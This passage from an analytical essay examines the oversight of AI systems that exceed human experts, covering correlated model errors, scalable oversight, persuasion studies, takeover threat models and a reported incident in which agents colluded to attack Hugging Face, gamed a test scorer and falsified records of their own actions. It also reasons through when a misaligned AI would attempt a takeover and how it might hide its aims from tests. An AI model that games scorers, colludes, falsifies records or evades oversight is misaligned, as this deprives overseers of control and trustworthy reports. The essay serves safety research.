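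Other tests of panels have been nearly as disappointing. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three older models that were each right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time, but Meta's Llama was wrong in 77 percent of the cases that DeepSeek's model got wrong. The best panel of three small models in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

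Human reviewers aren't independent either, since they read the same textbooks. Using different methods is a better way to get independent checks. A load test on a physical model of the bridge can reveal an error that every language model shares, because the result doesn't depend on what the language models learned. The Colombian study similarly recommends using better individual models, or models that work from the source material, rather than relying on consensus.

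### Consistent and scattered errors

Repeating a task reduces errors that vary from one attempt to the next but leaves those that every attempt shares. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic, measured how much of each kind AI models make. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

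Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance, so averaging the second model's answers gives 10. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

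The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still varied more than the shorter ones, although they were correct about as often. Small deviations can add up over many steps if nothing corrects them.

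*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer attempts are more scattered, but not that this reveals anything about the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions, whatever model answered them. This is a reasonable objection to the multiple-choice results, but it applies less easily to the programming tasks, where a model writes code instead of choosing from a list.

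Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less scattered than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more scattered on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task where models had to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI will more often fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In a blog post summarizing the study, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

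The blogger RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more scattered than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. He also thinks the paper's measure of incoherence is close to meaningless for superintelligence, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. Similarly, if an old model has an error of 20, half of it from variance, and a new one has an error of 2, nine-tenths of it from variance, the new model counts as more incoherent even though its error from variance has fallen from 10 to 1.8.

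Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologized for sloppy parts of the blog post and revised it to clarify that the measure is separate from a model's overall error. He still considers the link with task length extremely robust, and thinks the results on model size show that more intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less scattered. He would much prefer an AI whose errors are mostly variance, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and change over time. If a system deliberately hid its aims, the resulting errors would show up as bias.

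His defence of the ratio seems right, but the study can't support a forecast about TED-AI. The models it tested were small or are now old, and companies are working hard to make their successors carry out long tasks without losing track. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The result about long tasks is still useful, because people will want a TED-AI to do long tasks.

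Evidence that an AI's errors are scattered seems to conflict with evidence that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Both can be true, since a multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong answer, while a month-long project can go wrong in thousands of ways. Scattered errors are, in theory, easier to deal with. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. However, 32 copies of an AI can't each operate on the same patient and average the results. They can vote on a plan beforehand, but the vote won't prevent or correct a mistake that one of them makes during the operation.

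## Judging work that no human can check

When copies of an AI vote on a plan, someone still has to decide whether to act on the result. Today that person is often an expert. A senior engineer can reject a bad bridge design because she could produce a better one, or at least knows how bridges fail. A TED-AI would know more about bridges than she does, so she might approve a design with a flaw she has never heard of, or reject an excellent one because it looks strange.

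People already judge work they couldn't do themselves. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique, but she can ask a second surgeon or choose a hospital that inspectors rate highly. These methods work because the second surgeon and the inspectors' advisers know about as much as the first surgeon. Only another AI could give an equally expert second opinion on a TED-AI's work.

A bad judgment can do more damage in training than in use. If an engineer mistakenly approves a dangerous bridge design, one unsafe bridge may be built. But if developers use her approval as a reward, the AI learns to produce more designs like it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving people better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work than they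 can understand.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which is one reason to be less worried. It takes a while to work out by hand which two whole numbers larger than 1 multiply to give 8,051. Anyone who is told the answer, 83 and 97, can check it in a minute without knowing how to find such numbers or trusting whoever found them.

The program Lean can likewise check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. Speed is also easy to check, because a programmer can time the old program and the new one. In his interview with Dwarkesh, Greenblatt describes practice tasks in which an AI gets eight chips and has to train a small model to a given level of performance as fast as possible. The developers can see when the AI is halfway to its target, but a mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to working.

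In other work, checking an answer is at least as hard as producing it. If a government follows an AI's advice and signs a treaty, it may have to wait years to see what happens, and it will never see what would have happened without the treaty. In philosophy, there isn't even a delayed result. If an AI argued that people should care as much about the distant future as about the present, no experiment could show that it was wrong.

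Designing a successor AI involves some work that people can check and some that they can't. They can measure how fast the successor runs and how well it does on tests, but they also need to know whether it will stay honest in situations the tests didn't cover. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes keeping successors safe as an open-ended task full of conceptual problems, where people can't check the AI's output effectively.

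Checking a claim is easy when a single example settles it and hard when someone has to rule out every possible problem. A reviewer can confirm a flaw in a program within minutes once somebody points to the faulty line. She would have to understand all of a program's million lines to confirm that they contain no flaw. The claim that a successor AI has no hidden aims is of the harder type, and it is the one people would most want to check.

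Some research is only partly checkable. Like Ruthenis, Dwarkesh thinks AI's mathematical results lack major new ideas, and he expects such ideas to be harder to train for in AI research too. His example is scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. The idea eventually led to better models, but an AI that came up with it would be rewarded only after a long and expensive investigation.

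Greenblatt replies that AI already produces small new theories, and that AI research depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He expects training on small, checkable tasks to carry over fairly well to real AI research. If he is right, AI could become excellent at making its successors more capable before anyone could tell whether it was also making them safe.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

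Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check superhuman work, and OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, is an early test. About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data. It also warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

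Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI corrected 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

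About 2 percent of the manuscripts have been withdrawn or corrected. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, because much of the collection still hasn't been independently reviewed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts have trouble even reading some of the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague looked up one of his favorite problems in the collection and found the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The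 model may have found a real error or failed to follow a correct argument, and a mathematician who can't follow the argument either can't tell which.

Checking is also slow. In February, OpenAI entered First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors already knew the answers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts quickly began to doubt several solutions that had looked credible, but that a proper check would take them days. If one expert needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, compared with the model's three hours, checking them all would take 14 years.

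Lean removes most of this work, but people still have to check that the statement it verified is the one they care about. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have spent weeks trying to understand a proof that Lean hasn't checked.

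A more serious mismatch may have occurred in October, when OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The 1,147-page proof would solve part of another million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a very hostile blog post, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly rules out as a solution. If the critic is right, the proof could be flawless and still not solve the problem. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same critic complains that the physicists reviewing the work mostly checked that the code matched OpenAI's written claims.

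Mathematicians can at least have this argument, because the prize problem has an official description to compare with the code. Nobody has written a comparable description of a good foreign policy or a safe successor. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that mathematicians must still judge the assumptions and significance of even a formally verified result.

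### Training on approval

An AI trained on people's ratings learns to produce whatever they rate highly, including bad work whose flaws they miss.

Suppose half of an AI's business plans are sound and half are flawed. Its raters approve all of the sound plans and 40 percent of the flawed ones, so they approve 70 percent overall. If the AI improved its plans until 70 percent were sound, approval would rise to 82 percent. If it instead learned to write more confidently and add convincing charts, and the raters then approved 90 percent of the flawed plans, approval would rise to 95 percent even though the plans were no better.

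Training would favor the charts, since they earn more reward and are probably easier to learn. The charts would also weaken the incentive to improve the plans, because fixing every unsound plan would then raise approval by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 without the charts.

This is one reason an AI might seem clever before it does a job well. Another is that a polished style works in almost every field. Practice at writing convincing legal advice also helps an AI write convincing strategy, though knowing the law doesn't help nearly as much with strategy. The AI doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training can reward a convincing mistake that the AI doesn't know is a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra's apparent skill at pleasing automated graders may be a similar effect, with a program as the rater.

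The outcome depends on whether presentation affects what raters notice. If they caught 90 percent of flawed plans regardless of the charts, approval would start at 55 percent, and only better plans could raise it. Raters might get closer to this if they had more time, or if they rated old plans whose results they already knew. But an AI that knows more than its raters in every field can make mistakes they would miss no matter how long they looked.

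### Whether being convinced is evidence

A judge who can't check a plan might ask the AI to explain it, and then approve the plan only if the explanation convinces her. This works if sound plans are much easier to defend than unsound ones. Suppose she at first gives a plan a 50 percent chance of being sound. If the AI can convince her of 90 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of unsound ones, being convinced should raise her confidence to 82 percent. If it can instead convince her of 80 percent of unsound ones, her confidence should rise only to 53 percent.

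AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of people persuaded a total of 6,923 participants in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

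The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, got paid for an average of eight hours of research, and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of these debaters, 43 then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still ended up 4.1 points behind the AI.

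In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who specialized in such appeals raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6.

The accuracy results are an even stronger reason to doubt that people can judge an AI by its explanations. Participants could barely tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Persuasion seemed to depend instead on the number of claims, and the AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation.

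A professional judge should do better than these participants. They were ordinary people who spent about 14 minutes on a conversation and gave opinions on policy, where there is often no right answer. A judge could take a week, look up the AI's claims and sleep on the decision. Waiting weakens persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a judge who waits that long may have forgotten her reasons for approving a sound plan.

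She could also make the AI write less. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and roughly the debaters' writing speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, few enough for a judge to look up. This precaution is simple, but it only makes the AI as persuasive as some of the best human persuaders, who can also defend a false position.

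### Four methods for a weaker judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. The four best-known methods all try to give the judge an easier question in place of one the judge can't answer.

**Debate.** In a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and the one that convinces her gets the reward. One might argue that a bridge design is safe and the other that it isn't. The critic can point out that a certain bolt holds 20 tonnes but will have to carry 30, which the judge can look up without learning all of bridge engineering.

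Debate addresses one weakness that the persuasion experiments revealed, since their participants heard only one side. If both AIs are equally persuasive, the one arguing for the truth should have an advantage because its opponent has more to hide. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that this could fail if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, or if some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. A debater could also spread an error over such a long argument that its opponent can't identify any single false step.

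In weak-to-strong training, developers train a capable model on answers from a less capable judge and hope that it ends up better than the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. They had no superhuman AI to supervise, so they used a small model to train a larger one. The larger model often outperformed the small one, probably because it already had much of the relevant ability and the small model's answers only had to convey what the task was.

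Learning from an imperfect teacher works best when the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. If a teacher marks a random tenth of the answers wrongly, the correct rule is still the easiest thing for the student to learn. But if the teacher always prefers longer answers, the student can learn to write longer answers. Human mistakes on hard-to-check tasks are likely to have many such patterns, and a very capable student would be good at finding them.

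A task too large for one person to check can be split into parts that different people check. In a power station, for example, one person can check the pumps and another the wiring. The method can also be used in training AI. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a study by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

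Splitting work into parts that people can check fails when the mistake is in how the parts fit together. One part of a company's strategy might assume a million customers and another ten million, and each could look fine to the person checking it. Some work can hardly be split. Every step of a philosophical argument might follow from the one before, even though the argument starts from the wrong question.

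**AI assistance.** The judge can also ask another AI to look for flaws, explain unfamiliar terms and check facts. This helps most when the assistant finds something she can confirm herself, like the overloaded bolt, and least when it reports finding nothing. A weaker assistant may have missed a flaw, as GPT-5.6 Sol might when reading a newer model's proof. An equally capable assistant may make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking, because models' errors are correlated, and it could share that AI's hidden aims.

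Developers could use all four methods together, with an assistant that helps the judge follow a debate about one small part of a design. But each method needs a judge who can tell whether the answer to the last small question is right. *The Oversight Game* cites a 2024 study that found weaker models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large.

### How success falls as the gap widens

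Engels and colleagues tried to measure this effect. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and calculated how each model's skill at a game depended on its general ability. Their measure of skill was the Elo rating, which comes from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

Chance = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)]

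The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91 percent of those votes. The table shows how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent with that lead.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
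| Mafia | Work out, as a group of five, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. More capable judges did better in debate, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is encouraging. The estimates for all four games fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

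The figures already include the benefit of overseeing in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer succeeds 91 percent of the time against an opponent of equal ability and 50 percent of the time against one 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model, each stage covers 200 points and succeeds 76 percent of the time by the formula above. Both stages have to succeed, so the overall chance is 58 percent. A second intermediate model would lower it to 56 percent, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

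The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. Engels and colleagues calculated them from trend lines, and real games could turn out quite differently. In the backdoor games that the models played, even the strongest attackers won at most about half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The models are also old, and they pretended to be hostile only because the researchers told them to. The study is good evidence that a wider gap makes oversight harder and that the type of task matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about the chance of catching a dangerous TED-AI.

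A modest failure rate would still be alarming if the same risk came up repeatedly. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds of oversight after which people have an even chance of having lost control for good:

Rounds = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of permanent failure in each round. If p is 10 percent, the cumulative chance of failure reaches 50 percent after about 6.6 rounds. If a company released a new generation of AI every three months, that would take less than two years.

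In a more hopeful result from May 2026, groups of weaker overseers held a stronger agent's violations close to a chosen limit of 10 percent, at 9.7 percent in a programming test and 10.9 percent in a set of text-based games (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). The method adjusts how cautious the overseers are after each step, so they need to find out whether the step did any harm. In the programming test, they could do this quickly by running the code. If the work were a treaty or a successor AI, they might not find out for years, or until it was too late to adjust anything.

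## Systems with unintended goals and more than expert ability

An AI can give disastrous advice about a treaty without having any aim except to help. An AI with aims of its own would be much more dangerous, especially if it knew more than anyone who might try to stop it. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The argument that TED-AI could lead there has four premises:

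1. AI systems that beat human experts at practically everything could overpower people if they acted together.
2. Some of these systems may have aims that nobody intended.
3. Tests of their behaviour may not reveal those aims.
4. Past the TED-AI threshold, people have no superior expertise of their own to fall back on.

Moderate doubts about each of the four premises add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four a 41 percent chance. At 95 percent each, the combined chance is 81 percent, and at 50 percent each it is 6 percent. Even if all four are true, systems with unintended aims might never attempt a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step towards catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest.

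### Could AI systems overpower people?

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He describes four ways AI could have it.

| Who has the advantage | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One system | It tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
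| Several systems that can coordinate | They all join the attempt | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, and cut off ways to coordinate |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time, without a common plan | Very hard, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

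Preventing a single AI system from gaining a decisive advantage tends to create one for a group of systems. A company might need a superhuman security AI to stop a superhuman AI hacker. The two together could then do things that neither could do alone, and people would be relying on them not to cooperate. Ordinary software and tools that people can verify could do some of the security work instead. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly keep any single system from gaining a decisive advantage, but that some group of systems will probably gain one eventually if development continues unabated.

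The systems might not need a plan to act together. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at the same moment, and some might join in once they saw another system begin.

One objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power. A brilliant general in a prison cell can't conquer a country, and a TED-AI may be unable to load a washing machine. Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that warnings about human extinction are mostly vague and rarely explain, step by step, how AI would get from its current abilities to a catastrophe. Killing everyone would also be hard. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live across the world in very different conditions, so some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

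The usual reply is that people will give AI the power themselves. A company that lets AI run its factories will probably outcompete one that doesn't, and armies will face similar pressure. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post about a 2025 book on AI and extinction, thinks a takeover without earlier visible failures is highly unlikely. But the participant accepts that if AI models were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage. A takeover also wouldn't have to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki count a takeover as a catastrophe if people permanently lose any real influence over civilization's future, even if they prosper.

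Groups of humans already have similar power, since most armies could overthrow their governments if enough soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort with this depends on people's good motives and how much on other protections. One such protection is that soldiers have different backgrounds, so a plotter can't count on any of them to join. But copies of one AI have the same weights, so if one would join a plot, most of the others probably would too.

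### Would some of them have unintended aims?

Because a reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, AIs with different aims can earn it in training. An AI rewarded for pleasing customers might aim to help them, or only to get good ratings.

Many seemingly harmless aims could lead to conflict. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI that wanted good ratings might resist being shut down in order to keep collecting them. But as Sienicki and Sienicki note, this doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power. Whether one does depends on the system and the limits on what it can do. If Hägele and colleagues are right that advanced AI will mostly fail through scattered accidents, its copies may not pursue any one wrong aim for long enough to take over.

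The premise is only that some systems may have unintended aims, though, and developers haven't yet eliminated much simpler faults. One participant in the discussion of the *non-review* wants nobody to build more capable models until current ones almost never delete a whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. Companies say they will keep these problems under control, so it seems fair to ask them to show that they can. Another participant warns against aiming for a failure rate of zero, because researchers would then mistake any fall in the rate for progress.

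This warning seems right. If the share of conversations in which a model lies falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the drop alone doesn't show whether training made the model more honest or taught it which lies people catch.

### Would tests reveal those aims?

The Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI lists several reasons why behavioural tests can mislead. A scheming AI would pass them on purpose. An AI that isn't scheming might still behave differently when a test is obviously a test. Attackers could tamper with the AI's training data or, after the tests, feed it text that changes its behaviour and spreads to other copies. Some problems might appear only after the AI has worked for a very long time.

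Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people to King Lear, who must decide how much power to give each daughter before he gives up the throne. He has seen only how they behave while he is king.

How much a passed safety test lowers the risk depends on the share of dangerous systems the test catches. Suppose 10 percent of new systems have dangerous aims, and every harmless system passes. If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems, a pass lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, because most dangerous systems recognize the test, a pass lowers the risk to about 8 percent. Developers might not know which of these tests they have.

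Hiding an aim is hard, though. The participant who expects visible failures points out that a scheming AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Uneven ability strengthens this objection, because a system that is excellent at deception in English conversation might be careless in a spreadsheet. If it revealed something about its aim once in a million tasks, it would do so 1,000 times in a billion.

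People would still need to recognize those slips. They might also treat each one as an isolated bug and train it away without changing the goal that caused it.

An AI might also behave well for years without trying to hide anything, because it hasn't yet had a chance to take over. As another participant suggests, it might briefly consider a takeover, conclude that it can't win, and drop the subject. Monitors could easily miss such a short thought.

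### Would people have anything to fall back on?

Any human expert who took over a TED-AI's work would do it worse. Redwood Research expects that avoiding reliance on AI for decisions will become increasingly uncompetitive, and that methods of controlling untrusted AI will stop working once systems are capable enough.

But people often control others who know more than they do. A company's owners can dismiss a chief executive who is a far better manager than any of them. If they suspect her of fraud, they can hire an auditor, sue her or call the police. People could likewise use weaker AI systems they trust to watch a stronger one, and they don't need expertise in computer science to cut the power to a data center.

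These protections are weaker against TED-AI, because only another AI could be an equally capable auditor. Someone would also have to know when to cut the power, and be willing to do it even if hospitals depended on the same data center.

The premise may also put too much weight on the TED-AI threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can lose control of AI that doesn't surpass them in every domain if it is widely used or makes important decisions. An AI that surpassed human experts only in programming could do a great deal of damage through computers, so the danger may begin well before TED-AI exists.

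### The dispute over a first critical try

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI developers won't be able to learn from the failure that matters most. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider losing control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

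*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains that developers can safely test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to keep working afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make Bob, a co-worker, the dictator of a country and first tests him as the pretend dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

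Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to take over. To know whether the trick had worked, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and that theory would be untested in situations where the AI really could take over. The AI might also change a great deal as it became more capable, or build successors that worked differently. An earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, makes the narrower claim that people will have to rely on such a theory for at least some parts of an AI's design on the first high-stakes attempt.

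Carlsmith replies that having only one chance isn't alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but people don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People have also done some complex things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by learning enough from similar work at lower stakes. For Carlsmith, the central worry is whether people can do the same with AI. They might not be able to if AI systems were actively working to defeat the lower-stakes experiments.

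Some participants in the discussion of the *non-review* think the change from weak to dangerous AI will be gradual enough to learn from. On this view, there will be many Bobs, each somewhat more capable than the last. One will be the actual mayor of a town, and a later one will govern a province. In computer security, AI would match a top human expert, then a top team, then a leading national agency. If training were producing bad aims, the failures would grow from one stage to the next, and people would see them well before anyone died. Humanity could still ignore the failures, but it would have many chances to respond instead of one.

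Others answer that small steps don't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills them. If developers catch an AI scheming and fix their training methods, the fix is only really tested when a later AI is able to win against humans. One participant accepts this difference but doubts that it matters so much, because a fix may still work under new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

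A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a takeover would succeed.

How much warning people get depends partly on when an AI with bad aims would act. Suppose success is worth V to the AI, and failure costs it L because its developers would retrain it. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile when:

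p > L ÷ (V + L)

If the AI would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it should wait until its chance of success exceeds 90 percent, and people may see nothing before then. If it would lose only a ninth as much, it should act as soon as its chance exceeds 10 percent. An AI that expected a more capable successor to replace it within months would have little to lose by trying early. Such attempts would usually fail, and people would learn from them. The model assumes that an AI weighs the odds and stakes carefully, which an AI with uneven abilities may not do. Poor judgement would make early, clumsy attempts more likely.

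However, the chance of a successful takeover could rise very quickly even if most abilities improved slowly. Suppose a takeover requires five abilities, and an AI would succeed 99 percent of the time at four of them but only 5 percent at the fifth. Its overall chance is about 5 percent. If the next model succeeds 60 percent of the time at the fifth, the overall chance rises to about 58 percent. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about that much between March and September.

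Some warnings seem likely, since current systems already fail visibly and developers keep giving them more to do. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no earlier test can fully reproduce a real chance to take over. How dangerous this is depends on whether an AI would behave differently given that chance, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. Succeeding on that try wouldn't end the problem, because an even more powerful AI could follow.

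### Do the gaps protect people?

Morris and colleagues think an AI with very uneven abilities may be easier to control because it needs human help with parts of a complicated plan. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, programming and knowledge of biology. They suggest watching an AI's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, because a general improvement in the weakest may mean it is becoming able to carry out such plans.

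In the same paper, Morris and colleagues warn of a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. An AI might be superhuman at science or programming but lack the common sense to use those skills safely. If told to stop a computer virus as fast as possible, it might shut down every hospital network the virus could reach. They don't say which effect is larger, and they call for research into how unevenness relates to real risks.

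The risk of losing control of AI depends on which of its abilities are weak. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt argues that AI might take over before it has all the abilities needed to automate safety research, though he considers this unlikely. Safety research takes good judgement about confusing questions that no experiment can settle, and a takeover may not. To take over, an AI may need to find only one flaw in its safeguards, without knowing how to design safeguards that have none.

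Training could easily make AI good at attacking computer systems before it makes AI good at ensuring that other AI is safe, because a program can check whether an AI has broken into a computer but not whether a successor AI is trustworthy.

An AI that needs people's help may not need their informed consent. It could pay someone to move equipment without explaining what the equipment was for. AI is already better than professional fundraisers at getting strangers to give money, and persuading someone to do an odd job may not be much harder.

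Gaps in an AI's abilities could also help people by giving them weaknesses to exploit, as with the ring trick against KataGo. Researchers found that trick by training another program against a frozen copy of KataGo. Developers could search an AI for weaknesses this way before releasing it, but people who had already lost control of it probably couldn't.

An AI at the TED-AI threshold would need little human help. It might still attempt a takeover beyond its ability, and a failed attempt could kill a great many people.

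### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents a cybersecurity test. It had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Stealing the answers seems to have been less important.

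The incident supports the premise about unintended aims. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill at security work, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tests to help the group. An AI can evidently know what its developers would object to and give it little weight.

It also gives some support to the idea that copies of an AI tend to make the same choice. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Most of the activity came from a single internal model.

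The agents' judgement was much worse than their technical skill. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. This is close to the Golem Problem, because the agents used impressive ability to pursue a bad idea.

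The investigators found less evidence of scheming. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and wrote a summary with the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the scorer.

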